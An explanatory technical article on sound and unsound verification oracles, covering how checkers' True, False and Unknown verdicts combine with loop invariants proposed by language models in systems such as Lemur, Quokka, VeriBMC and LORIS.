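# Sound and unsound verification oracles: what a checker's verdict guarantees when a neural network proposes the answer

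## What True, False and Unknown commit a checker to

Program verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its *specification*, the formal statement of what it should do. A proof covers every possible run of the program, whereas testing covers only a few chosen inputs. Much of the method rests on a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. For decades, the hardest steps of a proof needed either a human expert or a search procedure that often ran out of time. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving those steps to large language models, which quickly produce plausible answers but are often wrong.

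A *verification oracle*, or *checker*, is a program that takes a claim about another program and answers True, False or Unknown. It is used to catch wrong answers from the *proposer*, the untrusted component that supplies the material to be checked, here usually a language model. The proposer's output may be a program, a proof or a single missing fact, and it remains a *candidate* until the checker accepts it. People who build such systems call the accepted candidates "verified". What that guarantees depends first on what each of the three answers commits the checker to, and commonly used checkers differ considerably on this.

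### Programs, runs and properties

An *execution*, or run, is one passage of a program from its start to its end (or on forever, if it never ends). A program that reads input has many executions. A *property* pairs a line of the program with a condition on the variables, and it holds for an execution if the condition is true every time the execution reaches that line. Programmers usually write properties into the code as `assert` statements. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, explain the basic notions with a program of this kind:

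```
x = 0;  y = 100;
while (y > 0) {
    x = x + 3;
    y = y - 5;
}
assert(x > y);
```

The statement `assert(c)` stands for "if `c` is false, jump to an error line". Proving the assertion therefore means proving that no execution reaches the error line.

`assume(c)` looks like an assertion, but an execution that reaches it with `c` false stops and counts neither for nor against the program. Pinto and colleagues define it as `if (!c) halt`. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the rule book of an annual competition between software verifiers, specifies an endless loop instead of a halt. The choice doesn't affect assertions, since the run never reaches a later line either way, but it would matter for a proof that the program always finishes. Engineers use assumptions to state what a piece of code may take for granted. For example, `assume(n > 0)` at the top of a function restricts the question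 to positive `n`. An assumption can also exclude too many runs. No run continues past `assume(false)`, so every later assertion holds, even `assert(1 == 2)`.

The program above has just one execution, twenty rounds long, and a checker could settle the assertion by running it. Most loops are less obliging. The number of rounds depends on the input, and no finite amount of running covers every case. A verifier then needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the loop is about to start another round, and still true when the loop condition fails and the program moves on. For this program Pinto and colleagues offer the candidate 5x + 3y = 300, and three small checks turn it into a proof of the assertion:

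1. Before the first round x is 0 and y is 100, and 5·0 + 3·100 = 300.
2. If the equation holds and the loop body runs once more, the new values give 5(x + 3) + 3(y − 5) = 5x + 15 + 3y − 15, which is still 300.
3. When the loop ends, y is at most 0. Then 5x = 300 − 3y is at least 300, so x is at least 60, and x is greater than y.

Nothing in the argument depends on the number of rounds. It would work just as well for a loop that ran a billion times.

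An *SMT solver* does this kind of algebra mechanically. It is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data has a solution, and verifiers use it to search for a counterexample to the claim. For the third check, the solver looks for whole numbers x and y with 5x + 3y = 300, y ≤ 0 and x ≤ y. No such pair exists, so the step holds for all values. If the solver had found a pair, the step would fail for those values.

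An invariant can be true without helping to prove the assertion. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program whose final assertion is `x != 700`. The invariant `x > 0` is correct but does not rule out 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" is also correct, and it proves the assertion because 700 leaves remainder 0. Automatic tools often get stuck because they lack an invariant that strong, and supplying one is among the main tasks researchers now give language models.

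### The query and its verdict

A checker takes a *query* (A, P, q), where P is a program, A is a set of properties the checker may assume, and q is the property to check. Pinto and colleagues call a query *valid* if every execution of P that satisfies the properties in A also satisfies q. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) defines nearly the same notion by inserting each assumption into P as an `assume` statement and requiring q to hold on every execution of the resulting program.

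The two definitions part ways in one corner, which someone building a system may well run into. Suppose the assumption stands after the assertion:

```
assert(x > 0);
assume(x > 0);
```

The two definitions differ for a run that begins with x = −1. Under the definition in words, the run is excluded because it violates the assumption, so the query is valid. In the code, however, the run fails the assertion before reaching the `assume`, so the query is invalid. Tools that insert `assume` statements follow the code, so the code definition is the one to use.

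The oracle is then a function V that takes a query and returns V(A, P, q), which is True, False or Unknown. Soundness has two halves:

- V is *sound for True* if, whenever V(A, P, q) = True, the query is valid.
- V is *sound for False* if, whenever V(A, P, q) = False, a *counterexample* exists: an execution of P that respects the assumptions and violates q.

A checker is called *sound*, with no qualifier, if it is sound for both True and False. Wu and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Pinto and colleagues all require both. The two properties are still worth distinguishing because a checker can have one without the other. For example, a program that answers True to every query is sound for False, since it never answers False, but its True answers prove nothing.

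Whether soundness for True or soundness for False matters more depends on how the verdict is used. A system that keeps every candidate judged True needs soundness for True, since a wrong False only makes it discard a good candidate. A company that sends an engineer to repair the code after every False needs soundness for False, because it can tolerate a missed bug more easily than a week of work on bugs that do not exist. Most systems that pair a language model with a checker are of the first kind.

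A sound checker answers True only when the query is valid and False only when it is invalid. Soundness does not guarantee that a valid query will receive True, because the checker may answer Unknown instead. A *complete* checker always answers True or False.

"Complete" has a related meaning for checkers that can only accept or reject. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines soundness and completeness for such a checker with two sets. For a given problem, let Y be the set of correct programs and Z the set of programs the checker accepts. The checker is sound if Z lies inside Y, so that every accepted program is correct, and complete if Y lies inside Z, so that every correct program is accepted. A rejection can mean either that the checker refuted the program or that it could not tell. If a sound checker with three verdicts never answers Unknown, it is also complete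 in this sense, since a valid query cannot receive False and so must receive True. The converse fails, because a checker could accept every correct program and answer Unknown on every faulty one.

Soundness by itself comes cheap, as the following oracle demonstrates:

```
def V(A, P, q):
    return Unknown
```

A checker that always answers Unknown is sound, because it never gives a wrong True or a wrong False, but it is useless. It would still have outscored four of the eleven verifiers for Java programs at SV-COMP 2026. The competition awards 2 points for a correct True and 1 for a correct False, deducts 32 for a wrong True and 16 for a wrong False, and scores Unknown as 0. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that those four verifiers finished below zero. Three of them were older entries without active support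 from their developers.

The organisers made the penalties steep so that one correct answer would not make up for a wrong one. A tool that answers True gains points on average only if 2p > 32(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right, so p must be above 16/17, or about 94 per cent. The threshold for False is the same. Below it, a tool scores better on average by answering Unknown.

So a claim that a checker is sound should also give the share of queries on which it reaches a verdict. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs in 2026, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks. Beyer and Strejček also count 7 false alarms and 3 wrong proofs against it, or roughly one wrong answer in 1,700, so it failed to answer far more often than it answered wrongly. CPAchecker, which came second, solved 21,632 tasks with 4 false alarms and no wrong proof. Error rates are probably somewhat higher on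 programs the developers haven't seen, because the competition tasks are public and developers see their tool's results and fix its bugs in a training phase before the final evaluation.

### Why Unknown cannot go away

It is tempting to treat Unknown as a defect that better engineering will one day remove. For programs in general, no engineering can. Suppose someone has written a V that always returns, always answers True or False, and is never wrong. Then anyone can write the following program, D:

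```
program D:
    if V({}, D, "the assertion below never fails") == True:
        assert(false)
    else:
        stop
```

Since V is a program, D can contain a copy of it. D passes its own text to that copy, using a standard trick available in every general-purpose language. If V answers True, D fails its assertion, so True was wrong. If V answers False, D stops without an error, so no counterexample exists and False was wrong. Therefore no V can always answer True or False correctly. A sound checker must answer Unknown about D or run forever. If it answers Unknown, D stops without an error, so the claim about D is true but V cannot confirm it. Adding a special case for D does not help, because the same construction produces a new D for the amended checker.

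The general result behind this is Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem. Wilf and colleagues cite it to conclude that no general-purpose analysis is both sound and complete for programs in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. Wei and colleagues note that finding loop invariants is also undecidable in general.

A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state the machine can be in. In practice there are too many states. A single 32-bit variable has about four billion possible values, and ten such variables have 2^320 possible combinations, a number with 97 digits.

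D is an artificial program, and the theorem does not determine how often a checker will return Unknown on code that people actually write. Unknown has more ordinary causes there, the most visible being running out of time. Wu and colleagues stop each call to their verifier after 30 seconds and record Unknown. SV-COMP allows 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory, and counts an exhausted limit or a crash as Unknown. UAutomizer on its own timed out on 20 of the 123 hard queries on which Pinto and colleagues tested their models. An Unknown of this sort depends on the time limit, the machine and the solver version, and a second attempt with a larger limit may return True or False. A larger limit cannot change a sound checker's True to False. People can tell later which Unknowns are worth retrying only if the limits are stored with the verdicts.

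Often the time runs out because the checker lacks an invariant. Wu and colleagues adapt an example from the 2023 competition, which in slightly simplified form reads:

```
uint32_t x = 0;
while (*) {
    x = x + 4;
    assert(x != 30);
}
```

The star means that the loop may end after any round. A person can easily see that x is always a multiple of 4 and that 30 is not. Yet 19 of the 24 participating tools failed to solve the task, including that year's overall winner. The loop can run for more than a billion rounds before a 32-bit x wraps round to 0, so checking the values one by one is slow. The invariant that would end the search, "x leaves remainder 0 on division by 4", uses an operation that does not appear in the program, while many tools build their candidate invariants from the operations and numbers in the code. GPT-4 consistently proposed the right invariant, but Wu and colleagues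 report that verifiers sometimes fail to reach a verdict even when given a strong one.

Unsupported features account for another share of Unknown verdicts. C is a large language whose meaning is loosely defined in places, and each verifier handles only part of it. The 2024 SV-COMP rules admitted a tool if it could read the input and start work on more than half of the training programs, which suggests that verifiers commonly meet code they cannot process.

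When a language model proposes the candidates, its formatting errors also produce Unknowns. Pinto and colleagues give the verdict Unknown to any candidate that is malformed or contains an operator with side effects, such as `++` or a plain `=`. In C, `x = 3` is an assignment, so a checker that inserted it into the program as an "invariant" would change the value of x and then give a verdict on a different program.

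### Which half each kind of checker can claim

Almost anything that returns "pass" or "fail" can play the part of the oracle, and builders have tried most of the possibilities. The commonest is a suite of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Wilf and colleagues show with a tiny example why this is unsound for True. The task is to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the suite consists of one test, which expects True for the input 3. This program passes:

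```
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 3
```

It is wrong about 2, 5, 7 and every other prime. More tests make the trick harder but never rule it out, because for any finite list of tests there is a program that looks up the expected answers and returns nonsense for all other inputs. A failed test, however, shows an input on which the program went wrong, so tests are sound for False, provided that the expected result was right.

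Daikon, a tool for guessing invariants, has the same weakness, though less obviously. It runs the program on test inputs, records the values of the variables, and reports the conditions that held in every run. If the starting value of y in the program with x and y above were an input, and every test run happened to start from 100, then "x is at most 60" would hold in every run and Daikon could report it. But if y started from 200, x would climb to 120. Pinto and colleagues call such methods unsound because the methods guarantee correctness only for observed executions.

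Wei and colleagues point out that the first study to evaluate language models on invariant generation, by Kexin Pei and colleagues in 2023, marked a model's answer correct if it matched what Daikon had reported. Neither verdict was sound, because an answer could earn credit for matching a false invariant or lose credit for stating a correct one differently. For example, the model wrote `a > 0` where Daikon had `a >= 1`, which is the same condition for whole numbers.

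Bounded model checking covers far more executions than testing. The tool sets a bound k, writes out the loop k times, turns the result into one large formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that leads to the error line. Any such input demonstrates a bug. If none exists, the program has no bug within k rounds for any input, but it could still have one in a later round. Sometimes the tool can also prove that no execution needs more than k rounds, in which case the result holds for every execution. For the program with x and y, a bound of 20 is enough. ESBMC, one of the two verifiers in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, uses induction to extend bounded checks to unbounded loops.

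Abstract interpretation, by contrast, replaces the exact set of states that a program can reach with a coarser description that is certain to include all of them. If that description contains no error, neither does the program, so True is sound. An alarm, however, may come from the coarseness of the description. For example, an analysis that keeps only a range for each variable finds x ≥ 0 and −4 ≤ y ≤ 0 after the loop in the program with x and y. Those ranges include x = y = 0, which would violate `x > y`, so the analysis raises an alarm even though the program is correct. Such an alarm should therefore count as Unknown. Goblint, a verifier built on abstract interpretation, treats alarms this way. In the 2026 competition, all its points came from True answers, on 10,364 tasks, with no wrong proofs.

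Deductive verifiers, such as Verus for Rust programs, require the programmer or the proposer to supply the invariants and pass the rest to an SMT solver. Proof assistants such as Lean require a complete formal proof, and a small component called the *kernel* checks each step. Both are sound for True as long as their *trusted base*, everything that has to work for a True verdict to mean what it should, is correct. Neither returns False merely because it fails to find or accept a proof.

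| Checker | Basis of the verdict | Sound for True? | Sound for False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Runs on chosen inputs | No | Yes, if the test expects the right result |
| Daikon's invariants | Conditions that held in all observed runs | No | Only for a condition that an observed run broke; absence from the output refutes nothing |
| Bounded model checking | All runs up to a fixed number of loop rounds | No, unless the tool also shows that no run goes past the bound | Yes |
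| Abstract interpretation | A coarse description that covers every run | Yes | No; an alarm amounts to Unknown |
| Deductive verifiers (Verus, Dafny) | Formulas that an SMT solver has to prove | Yes, up to the trusted base | No; a failed proof amounts to Unknown |
| Proof assistants (Lean) | A formal proof that the kernel checks | Yes, up to the trusted base | Only if someone proves the negation |
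| Automatic verifiers (UAutomizer, CPAchecker) | A search for a proof and for a counterexample | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |

The table's entries describe methods in general. An implementation can have bugs, as UAutomizer's three wrong proofs show, and a configuration can turn off part of what makes the method sound. The table has no row for a language model that reads a program and judges it correct, because such a model can guarantee neither its True verdicts nor its False ones.

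### Misreading a verdict

Most systems that use a checker's verdicts sort three verdicts (True, False and Unknown) into two branches, accept and reject. Mistakes can occur in this sorting even when the checker is flawless.

Treating Unknown as False means rejecting correct work. Wilf and colleagues give an example of a Verus function that returns the largest element of a list. Its loop has two invariants, which state that no element so far exceeds the current maximum and that the current maximum occurs among the elements so far. With these invariants, Verus proves the function correct. Without them the proof fails, although the compiled program is the same, because only the verifier uses the invariants. Verus reports the failure as an error, which looks like a refutation but is an Unknown. For this reason, Wilf and colleagues trained their model only on accepted programs, since methods that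 also penalise rejected programs could have penalised correct solutions.

The difference between False and Unknown is useful information. Lemur, the system of Wu and colleagues, prompts the model to repair a proposed invariant if the verifier refutes it, and to propose a stronger one if the invariant fails to settle the goal and the verdict is Unknown. A system that stored both outcomes as "failed" could not choose between these prompts.

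Reading Unknown as True is worse, since it lets faulty programs through. Consider:

```
x = 0;
while (x < 1000000000) {
    x = x + 1;
}
assert(x != 1000000000);
```

The program has only one run, and the assertion fails on it. A checker that works through the loop one iteration at a time will hit a 30-second limit long before the loop ends and return Unknown. If the surrounding code accepts every candidate for which `verdict != False`, it will add this program to the verified set. Few people would write that rule deliberately, but it tends to get in through error handling. For instance, a script might search the checker's output for a counterexample and accept the program when it finds none, even though the checker crashed before printing anything. The safe rule is to accept a candidate only when the checker explicitly returns True.

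Reporting True after a bounded check is a subtler mistake, because the tool has established something. Take the program of Wu and colleagues that adds 4 to x in each round, and change the assertion from `x != 30` to `x != 40`. The original assertion holds for any number of rounds, but the new one fails in the tenth. A bounded model checker with a bound of 9 finds no violation in either program, so it gives both the same report. "No bug in the first nine rounds" is true of both, but shortening it to "True" would make it false for the changed program. If a later decision depends on the bound, the bound belongs in the property, so that the checker can answer True to "the assertion holds in the first nine rounds".

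The word "sound" also has more than one meaning. SV-COMP's rules treat a missed bug as a sign of an "unsound analysis" and a false alarm as a sign of an "incomplete analysis", so soundness there covers only True. Wilf and colleagues use the word in the same way. In research on bug finding, however, a tool is sometimes called sound if every bug it reports is real, which is soundness for False. A good test suite is sound in this second sense, although Wilf and colleagues treat tests as the standard example of an unsound checker. A tool that is sound only in the bug finders' sense gives no support to a system that keeps candidates because no bug is found.

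## Combining verdicts when a model supplies the missing step

When a checker answers Unknown because it lacks a loop invariant, a language model can propose one. The checker then has two queries to answer instead of one, whether the candidate is an invariant and whether the goal follows from it. The system needs a rule for combining the two verdicts. The usual rule is short, and its proof shows which parts of the system must be correct for the final answer to be correct.

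### The decision table

Let the original query be (A, P, q), and let the candidate I be a condition together with the line of P at which it should hold. The system sends the checker two queries:

- The *correctness check*, V(A, P, I), settles whether I holds every time a run reaches its line.
- The *sufficiency check*, V(A ∪ {I}, P, q), settles whether the goal q holds if the checker may take I for granted.

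In code, the candidate becomes an `assert` in the correctness check and an `assume` on the same line in the sufficiency check. Wei and colleagues and Pinto and colleagues combine the answers in the same way:

| Correctness check | Sufficiency check | Outcome for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| any verdict | False | False |
| any other combination | | Unknown |

The True outcome requires the checker to be sound for True on both queries. In any run of P that respects A, I holds whenever the run reaches I's line, because the correctness check returned True. The inserted `assume` therefore never stops the run, so it is also a run of the program in the sufficiency check. That check returned True as well, so q holds on every such run.

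Reporting False requires only that the sufficiency check be sound for False. When that check returns False, some run of P with the inserted `assume` violates q. An `assume` can stop a run but cannot alter it, so the same steps are possible in P without the `assume`, and they violate q there too. This holds whether or not the candidate is correct, so a system can report False as soon as the sufficiency check returns False.

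True outcomes in the table depend only on True verdicts, so they can be trusted even if the checker is sound only for True. If the checker refutes the candidate, only the model's guess has failed, and the goal remains open.

The program with x and y shows the table at work. Its goal is x > y and the candidate is 5x + 3y = 300, placed at the start of the loop body. The correctness check receives this program:

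```
x = 0;  y = 100;
while (y > 0) {
    assert(5*x + 3*y == 300);
    x = x + 3;
    y = y - 5;
}
```

The sufficiency check receives this one:

```
x = 0;  y = 100;
while (y > 0) {
    assume(5*x + 3*y == 300);
    x = x + 3;
    y = y - 5;
}
assert(x > y);
```

The algebra from the earlier proof still applies, so the equation holds at the start of every round and the correctness check can return True. The sufficiency check assumes the equation and only has to cover the exit from the loop, when x exceeds y. Both checks return True, so the outcome is True.

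UAutomizer, working alone, found an invariant for this program that lists 21 cases in 603 characters, which is close to following all twenty rounds. Pinto and colleagues report that the 18-character equation halves the verification time.

The False row applies only when a False comes with a real run of the program, so it may not hold after a change of checker. Some tools instead look for any *state*, meaning any set of values, that satisfies the candidate and violates the goal, whether or not the program can reach it. Given the weak candidate x ≥ 0, such a tool could return x = 0 and y = 0, which satisfies the candidate, ends the loop and violates the goal x > y. No run reaches that state and the goal is true, so a system that applied the False row would report a bug in a correct program. VeriBMC (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*) uses the checker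 ESBMC in a mode of this kind and correctly treats the failure as a sign that the candidate is too weak.

### A false candidate for a false goal

Now suppose the goal is x < 60, which is false because the program ends with x equal to 60. The model proposes the candidate 5x + 3y = 299, which is also false.

In the sufficiency check, the run enters the loop with x = 0 and y = 100. The sum is 300, not 299, so the `assume` stops the run in its first round. Because no run reaches the final assertion, none can violate it. The claim is therefore *vacuously* true, and a sound checker can answer True. In this program the candidate works like `assume(false)`, so it would also "prove" any other assertion after the loop.

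Only the correctness check prevents a wrong verdict of True. A sound checker will not return True for that check, because the first round is a counterexample, so the outcome is Unknown. It is not False, even though the goal is false, because neither query produced a run that violates the goal.

Suppose instead that the checker has a bug and wrongly returns True for the candidate. Both verdicts are then True, so the system certifies that x ends below 60. The sufficiency verdict was correct, and the only mistake was about an intermediate statement that the user never asked about and may never see.

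### Lemur and longer chains of subgoals

Often the correctness check returns Unknown because the candidate needs another invariant to support it. Lemur, the system of Wu and colleagues, handles this by making the candidate a new goal. It keeps a list of goals, called the *trail*, and at most one assumption at a time. The trail starts with only the original goal. The checker works on the last goal in the trail, and eight rules determine what may happen next. In the table, p is a goal and q is a candidate that the model proposed to support it.

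| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The checker answers Unknown on p | The model offers q, which becomes the assumption |
| Repair 1 | The checker still answers Unknown on p when it assumes q | A revised candidate replaces q |
| Decide | The checker answers True on p when it assumes q | q joins the trail as the next goal, and the assumption is empty again |
| Repair 2 | The checker refutes q, now a goal | q leaves the trail, and a corrected version becomes the assumption for p |
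| Backtrack | The checker does not answer True on q, now a goal | q leaves the trail, and a different candidate becomes the assumption for p |
| Success 1 | The checker answers True on the last goal without any assumption | Lemur reports that the original goal holds |
| Success 2 | The checker answers True on p when it assumes the *negation* of q, and q is stable | Lemur reports that the original goal holds |
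| Fail | The checker refutes the original goal, with or without an assumption | Lemur reports that the original goal is false |

Wu and colleagues illustrate the rules with a loop that starts x at 0, adds 4 each round and asserts `x != 30`. Suppose the model first proposes that x is even. This is true, but the checker returns Unknown because 30 is also even. Repair 1 then produces "x is divisible by 4". The checker confirms that this implies the assertion, and Decide makes the new candidate a goal. The checker proves it, because adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another multiple of 4, and Success 1 ends the search.

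In another branch of the illustration, the model proposes that x leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. This is false at the start, when x is 0, so assuming it stops the run before the assertion. The checker therefore correctly reports that the goal follows, and Decide adds the false candidate to the trail. The checker then cannot prove the candidate, and Backtrack removes it. Lemur thus accepts vacuous implications and relies on the later attempt to prove the subgoal to catch them.

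Lemur's first soundness theorem states that if Lemur reports success, the original goal holds on every run. Decide is the only rule that lengthens the trail of goals, and it applies only after the checker has returned True for the claim that the new goal implies the previous one. Every goal in the trail therefore implies the original, so once the checker proves the last goal outright, the original goal follows. A second theorem covers Fail, by the same argument as the False row of the decision table.

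When Lemur reports success, every step relies on the checker's True verdicts being sound. When it reports failure, it relies on a single False verdict on the original goal. False verdicts on subgoals only guide the search, so if the checker wrongly refuted a good subgoal, Lemur would waste time finding a replacement, but its final answer would still be right.

Success 2 lets Lemur use a wrong subgoal by splitting the problem into two cases. Suppose a program reads a number n, never changes it, and sets x to 0. It then loops 100 times, adding 1 to x if n is at least 0 and subtracting 1 otherwise. The goal is to prove that x does not end at 0. The model proposes the subgoal "n is at least 0", which is false for some inputs. The goal still follows from either the subgoal or its negation, since x ends at 100 in the first case and −100 in the second. Every run falls under one of these cases, so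 the goal holds.

The split is safe only if the subgoal is *stable*, meaning that within any one run it is either true every time the run reaches its line or false every time. In the program with x and y, suppose the goal is x < 60, which is false, and the subgoal is x = 0 at the start of the loop body. Assuming x = 0 stops the run in the second round, when x is 3, and assuming x is not 0 stops it in the first. The checker can correctly answer True both times even though the goal is false, because neither check covers the real run, which passes from one case into the other. This cannot happen in the earlier example, where n never changes.

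The rules do not guarantee that the search ends. The model might keep generating useless candidates for one goal, or the trail might grow forever, with each new goal implying the last and none of them provable. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the number of candidates for each goal and admit a candidate only if its line comes before the line of the current goal. Line numbers cannot decrease forever, so the trail has a maximum length, and their termination theorem states that the algorithm always ends with success, failure or Unknown. However, the ordering rule prevents the checker from using one candidate at the start of a loop to prove another at the same spot, so it must prove each one alone or with candidates from earlier lines.

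### What the guarantee depends on

None of these proofs uses any property of the proposer, such as the model's accuracy, its training or its reasons for offering a candidate. The same guarantee would hold for a program that printed random formulas, though the checker would accept very little of its output. VeriBMC comes fairly close to demonstrating this. Before it calls a language model, it mechanically lists simple comparisons between the variables and constants in a loop and sends them to ESBMC, just as it later sends the model's candidates.

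The proofs depend on the checker being sound for True. The section "Finding where a checker can be wrong" explains how a checker can give a wrong True. The proofs also depend on the surrounding code getting several things right, and a mistake in any of them can certify a false program even if the checker never errs.

The two queries must place the candidate on the same line. In the program with x and y, 5x + 3y = 300 is true at the start of the loop body but false between the two assignments. In the first round, x is already 3 at that point while y is still 100, so the sum is 315. If a system proved the candidate at the start of the body but assumed it one line lower, the `assume` would stop the run and the false goal x < 60 would pass. Language models make this mistake more likely. Wu and colleagues found that GPT models often wrote a good condition with a slightly wrong line number, so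 they marked the permitted places with comments such as `// Line A` and had the model choose among those.

Another condition is that inserting the candidate must not change the program. In C, the expression `(x = 0) == 0` assigns 0 to x and then compares the result with 0, which is always true. If a model proposes this expression as a candidate for the goal x < 60, the correctness check returns True because the assertion never fails. The sufficiency check also returns True, because the expression resets x to 0 at the start of each round and x ends at 3. Both verdicts are correct for the modified programs that the checker received, but they guarantee nothing about the original program.

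Wei and colleagues guard against this in Quokka with a filter that, like the one Pinto and colleagues use, rejects any candidate containing an operator with side effects. The filter also requires the expected format and a permitted line. It detects side effects by checking for a list of forbidden symbols, so it misses a call to a function that changes a variable. Quokka leaves other invalid expressions to the C parser and the verifier, but the parser accepts such a call because it is valid C.

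Giving the model fewer places to write is safer. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, do this for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their model returns only a list of invariant expressions for each loop, and its instructions forbid writing statements or changing the specification. The system removes the old invariants from a copy of the original program and inserts the new expressions, ignoring proposals for any loop outside the method under repair. The code and the specification therefore always come from the original file.

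*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) enforces the same separation for complete proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. Its model can edit only the proof script, so it cannot replace the theorem with an easier one. The model may not use `admit`, a command that treats a gap in a proof as filled, and a proof counts only when Rocq accepts all of it.

The checker must also interpret the program the way the machine executes it. Suppose a loop starts a 32-bit unsigned x at 0 and adds 3 in each round, and the goal is to prove that x is never 2. If integers have no upper limit, "x is divisible by 3" is an invariant and proves the goal. On a real machine, x reaches 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit value, and the next addition wraps it round to 2. (The similar loop that adds 4 is safe, because 2^32 is divisible by 4.) Pirzada and colleagues describe VeriBMC as "sound by construction", since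 ESBMC checks every candidate. However, the total for their best configuration includes 14 tasks that ESBMC could prove only with unlimited integers, and those proofs, though they may be faultless, apply to an idealised program.

Finally, every part of a proof has to succeed before any part counts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, which breaks the problem into separate conditions. It checks each one on the supposition that its premises hold, whether or not it has managed to prove them. Suppose a model tries to prove the false goal x < 60 with two candidates, x < 60 and x < 57. There are five conditions:

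1. x < 60 holds before the loop. It does, since x is 0.
2. x < 57 holds before the loop. It does.
3. If both candidates hold at the start of a round, x < 60 holds at the end. It does, because x was below 57 and grew by 3.
4. If both hold at the start of a round, x < 57 holds at the end. It may not: 54 becomes 57.
5. If both hold when the loop ends, the goal holds. It does.

Four of the five conditions pass. A system that kept each candidate whose own conditions had passed would keep the false candidate x < 60, because condition 3 passed only by assuming the other false candidate. Li and colleagues accept a set of invariants only when all the conditions pass.

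VeriBMC can safely keep part of a candidate because it tests each part separately. In an example from Pirzada and colleagues, a program starts x at 1 and y at an unknown value. While x is at most 10, it sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y ends below 10. The model proposes "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The first part is wrong because y can start at any value. The second part passes its test and proves the goal, because x is above 10 when the loop ends, so x + y must be 11 and y is at most 0. However, testing parts separately also discards any part that can be proved only with the help of another.

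### What soundness leaves to the proposer

The soundness proof does not guarantee that the model's candidates are useful, meaning that they make both checks easier than the original query. A model that always proposed "true" would pass every correctness check, but the sufficiency check would then be the original query. A model that always repeated the goal would make the sufficiency check trivial, but leave all the difficulty in the correctness check.

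Soundness also does not guarantee speed or completeness. The candidate 5x + 3y = 299 led to a verdict of Unknown, although a checker that ran the program for twenty rounds would have returned False. For this reason, Pinto and colleagues run the two checks alongside the original query and take whichever answer arrives first. A poor candidate then uses processor time but does not delay the result.

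A correct invariant often doesn't speed up verification. On 123 hard tasks, GPT-5.2's candidate invariants were correct 72 per cent of the time but sped up verification on only 37 per cent of tasks. The average time, including the model's response time, fell from 193 to 163 seconds. Of the 20 tasks on which UAutomizer alone had timed out, two or three per run were solved with GPT-5.2's candidates.

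The first results with Lemur looked more dramatic, partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the tasks. In 2023, with GPT-4 as the proposer, Lemur solved 107 of 133 small single-loop programs. ESBMC alone solved 68, and Code2Inv, an earlier system that trained a neural network specially for finding invariants, solved 92. Lemur also solved 25 of 47 competition tasks, while ESBMC and UAutomizer solved one each. Wu and colleagues had picked those 47 because neither tool could solve them in ten minutes, so both were bound to score near zero. Wei and colleagues later drew another 50 tasks at random from those that UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes, and Lemur solved 12. That rate is lower, but it shows that Lemur's benefit was not confined to the original selection.

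Quokka is much simpler than Lemur because it has no repair and no chain of subgoals. The model proposes one invariant for one loop, the two checks run in parallel, and the decision table gives the answer. Wei and colleagues tested it on 866 tasks from SV-COMP. With GPT-5.2, the checker verified 710 of the proposed invariants. Quokka solved 21 more tasks than UAutomizer alone under a 60-second limit and one more under a 500-second limit. Most of the 710 were therefore correct statements about programs that UAutomizer could already handle, so they were useful mainly if they saved time.

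Quokka's simple design nevertheless did better than Lemur's elaborate one. When Wei and colleagues gave Lemur the same model, it added 13 tasks at 60 seconds. On Lemur's own 47 tasks, it solved 20 within 500 seconds, while Quokka solved 24. Wei and colleagues suggest that Lemur loses time by checking many candidates in sequence, especially in programs with several loops, where there are many more possible placements. Both systems have the same kind of soundness proof, so the comparison concerns only speed and the number of tasks solved.

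To find out why correct candidates so often failed to help, Wei and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen cases in which verification had timed out:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The candidate repeated the goal | 19 |
| The candidate nearly repeated the goal | 4 |
| The candidate was trivial, for example a simple bound | 9 |
| The candidate was wrong | 7 |
| The candidate was correct, but the goal itself was false | 6 |
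| The candidate was strong, and the checker still timed out | 5 |

Almost half of the candidates were the goal itself or a close copy. In one case, the goal was y² − 2x + y = 0 and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. In another case, a loop added 1 to both c and y in each round, and the model proposed c = y. A person can prove that easily, but the program also contained a sixth-degree polynomial, and the solver ran out of time. The checker's limits were therefore part of the problem, though a smaller part than the model's tendency to restate the goal. More time helps up to a point. Quokka solved 761 tasks with a limit of 1,200 seconds and 763 with 1,800.

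Results from 2026 are higher on the standard sets of small programs. VeriBMC's best configuration, with a model that ran on a local machine, solved all 133 of the tasks on which Lemur had managed 107, and 431 of 499 tasks overall. Some of these results did not depend on the model, since ESBMC needed no invariant for 114 of the tasks and the mechanically listed comparisons settled another 75. LORIS, the system of Li and colleagues, solved 445 of 460 single-loop programs in at least one of five attempts. When a candidate fails, LORIS has the model write out its reasoning, translates the steps into formulas and uses an SMT solver to find the one that does not follow. In one case the model had inferred from j > m that j must be m + 1. After LORIS reported this error, the model added the missing bound j ≤ m + 1.

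ProofCoder produced complete Rocq proofs for 60 per cent of 280 tasks, compared with 47 per cent for the earlier system AutoRocq. Nobody knows whether a proof exists for many of those tasks, so some of the failures may be on tasks that have no proof. King and Koutavas fine-tuned a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, partly on deliberately broken invariants. This raised the share of 472 Dafny programs it could verify from 8 to 51 per cent.

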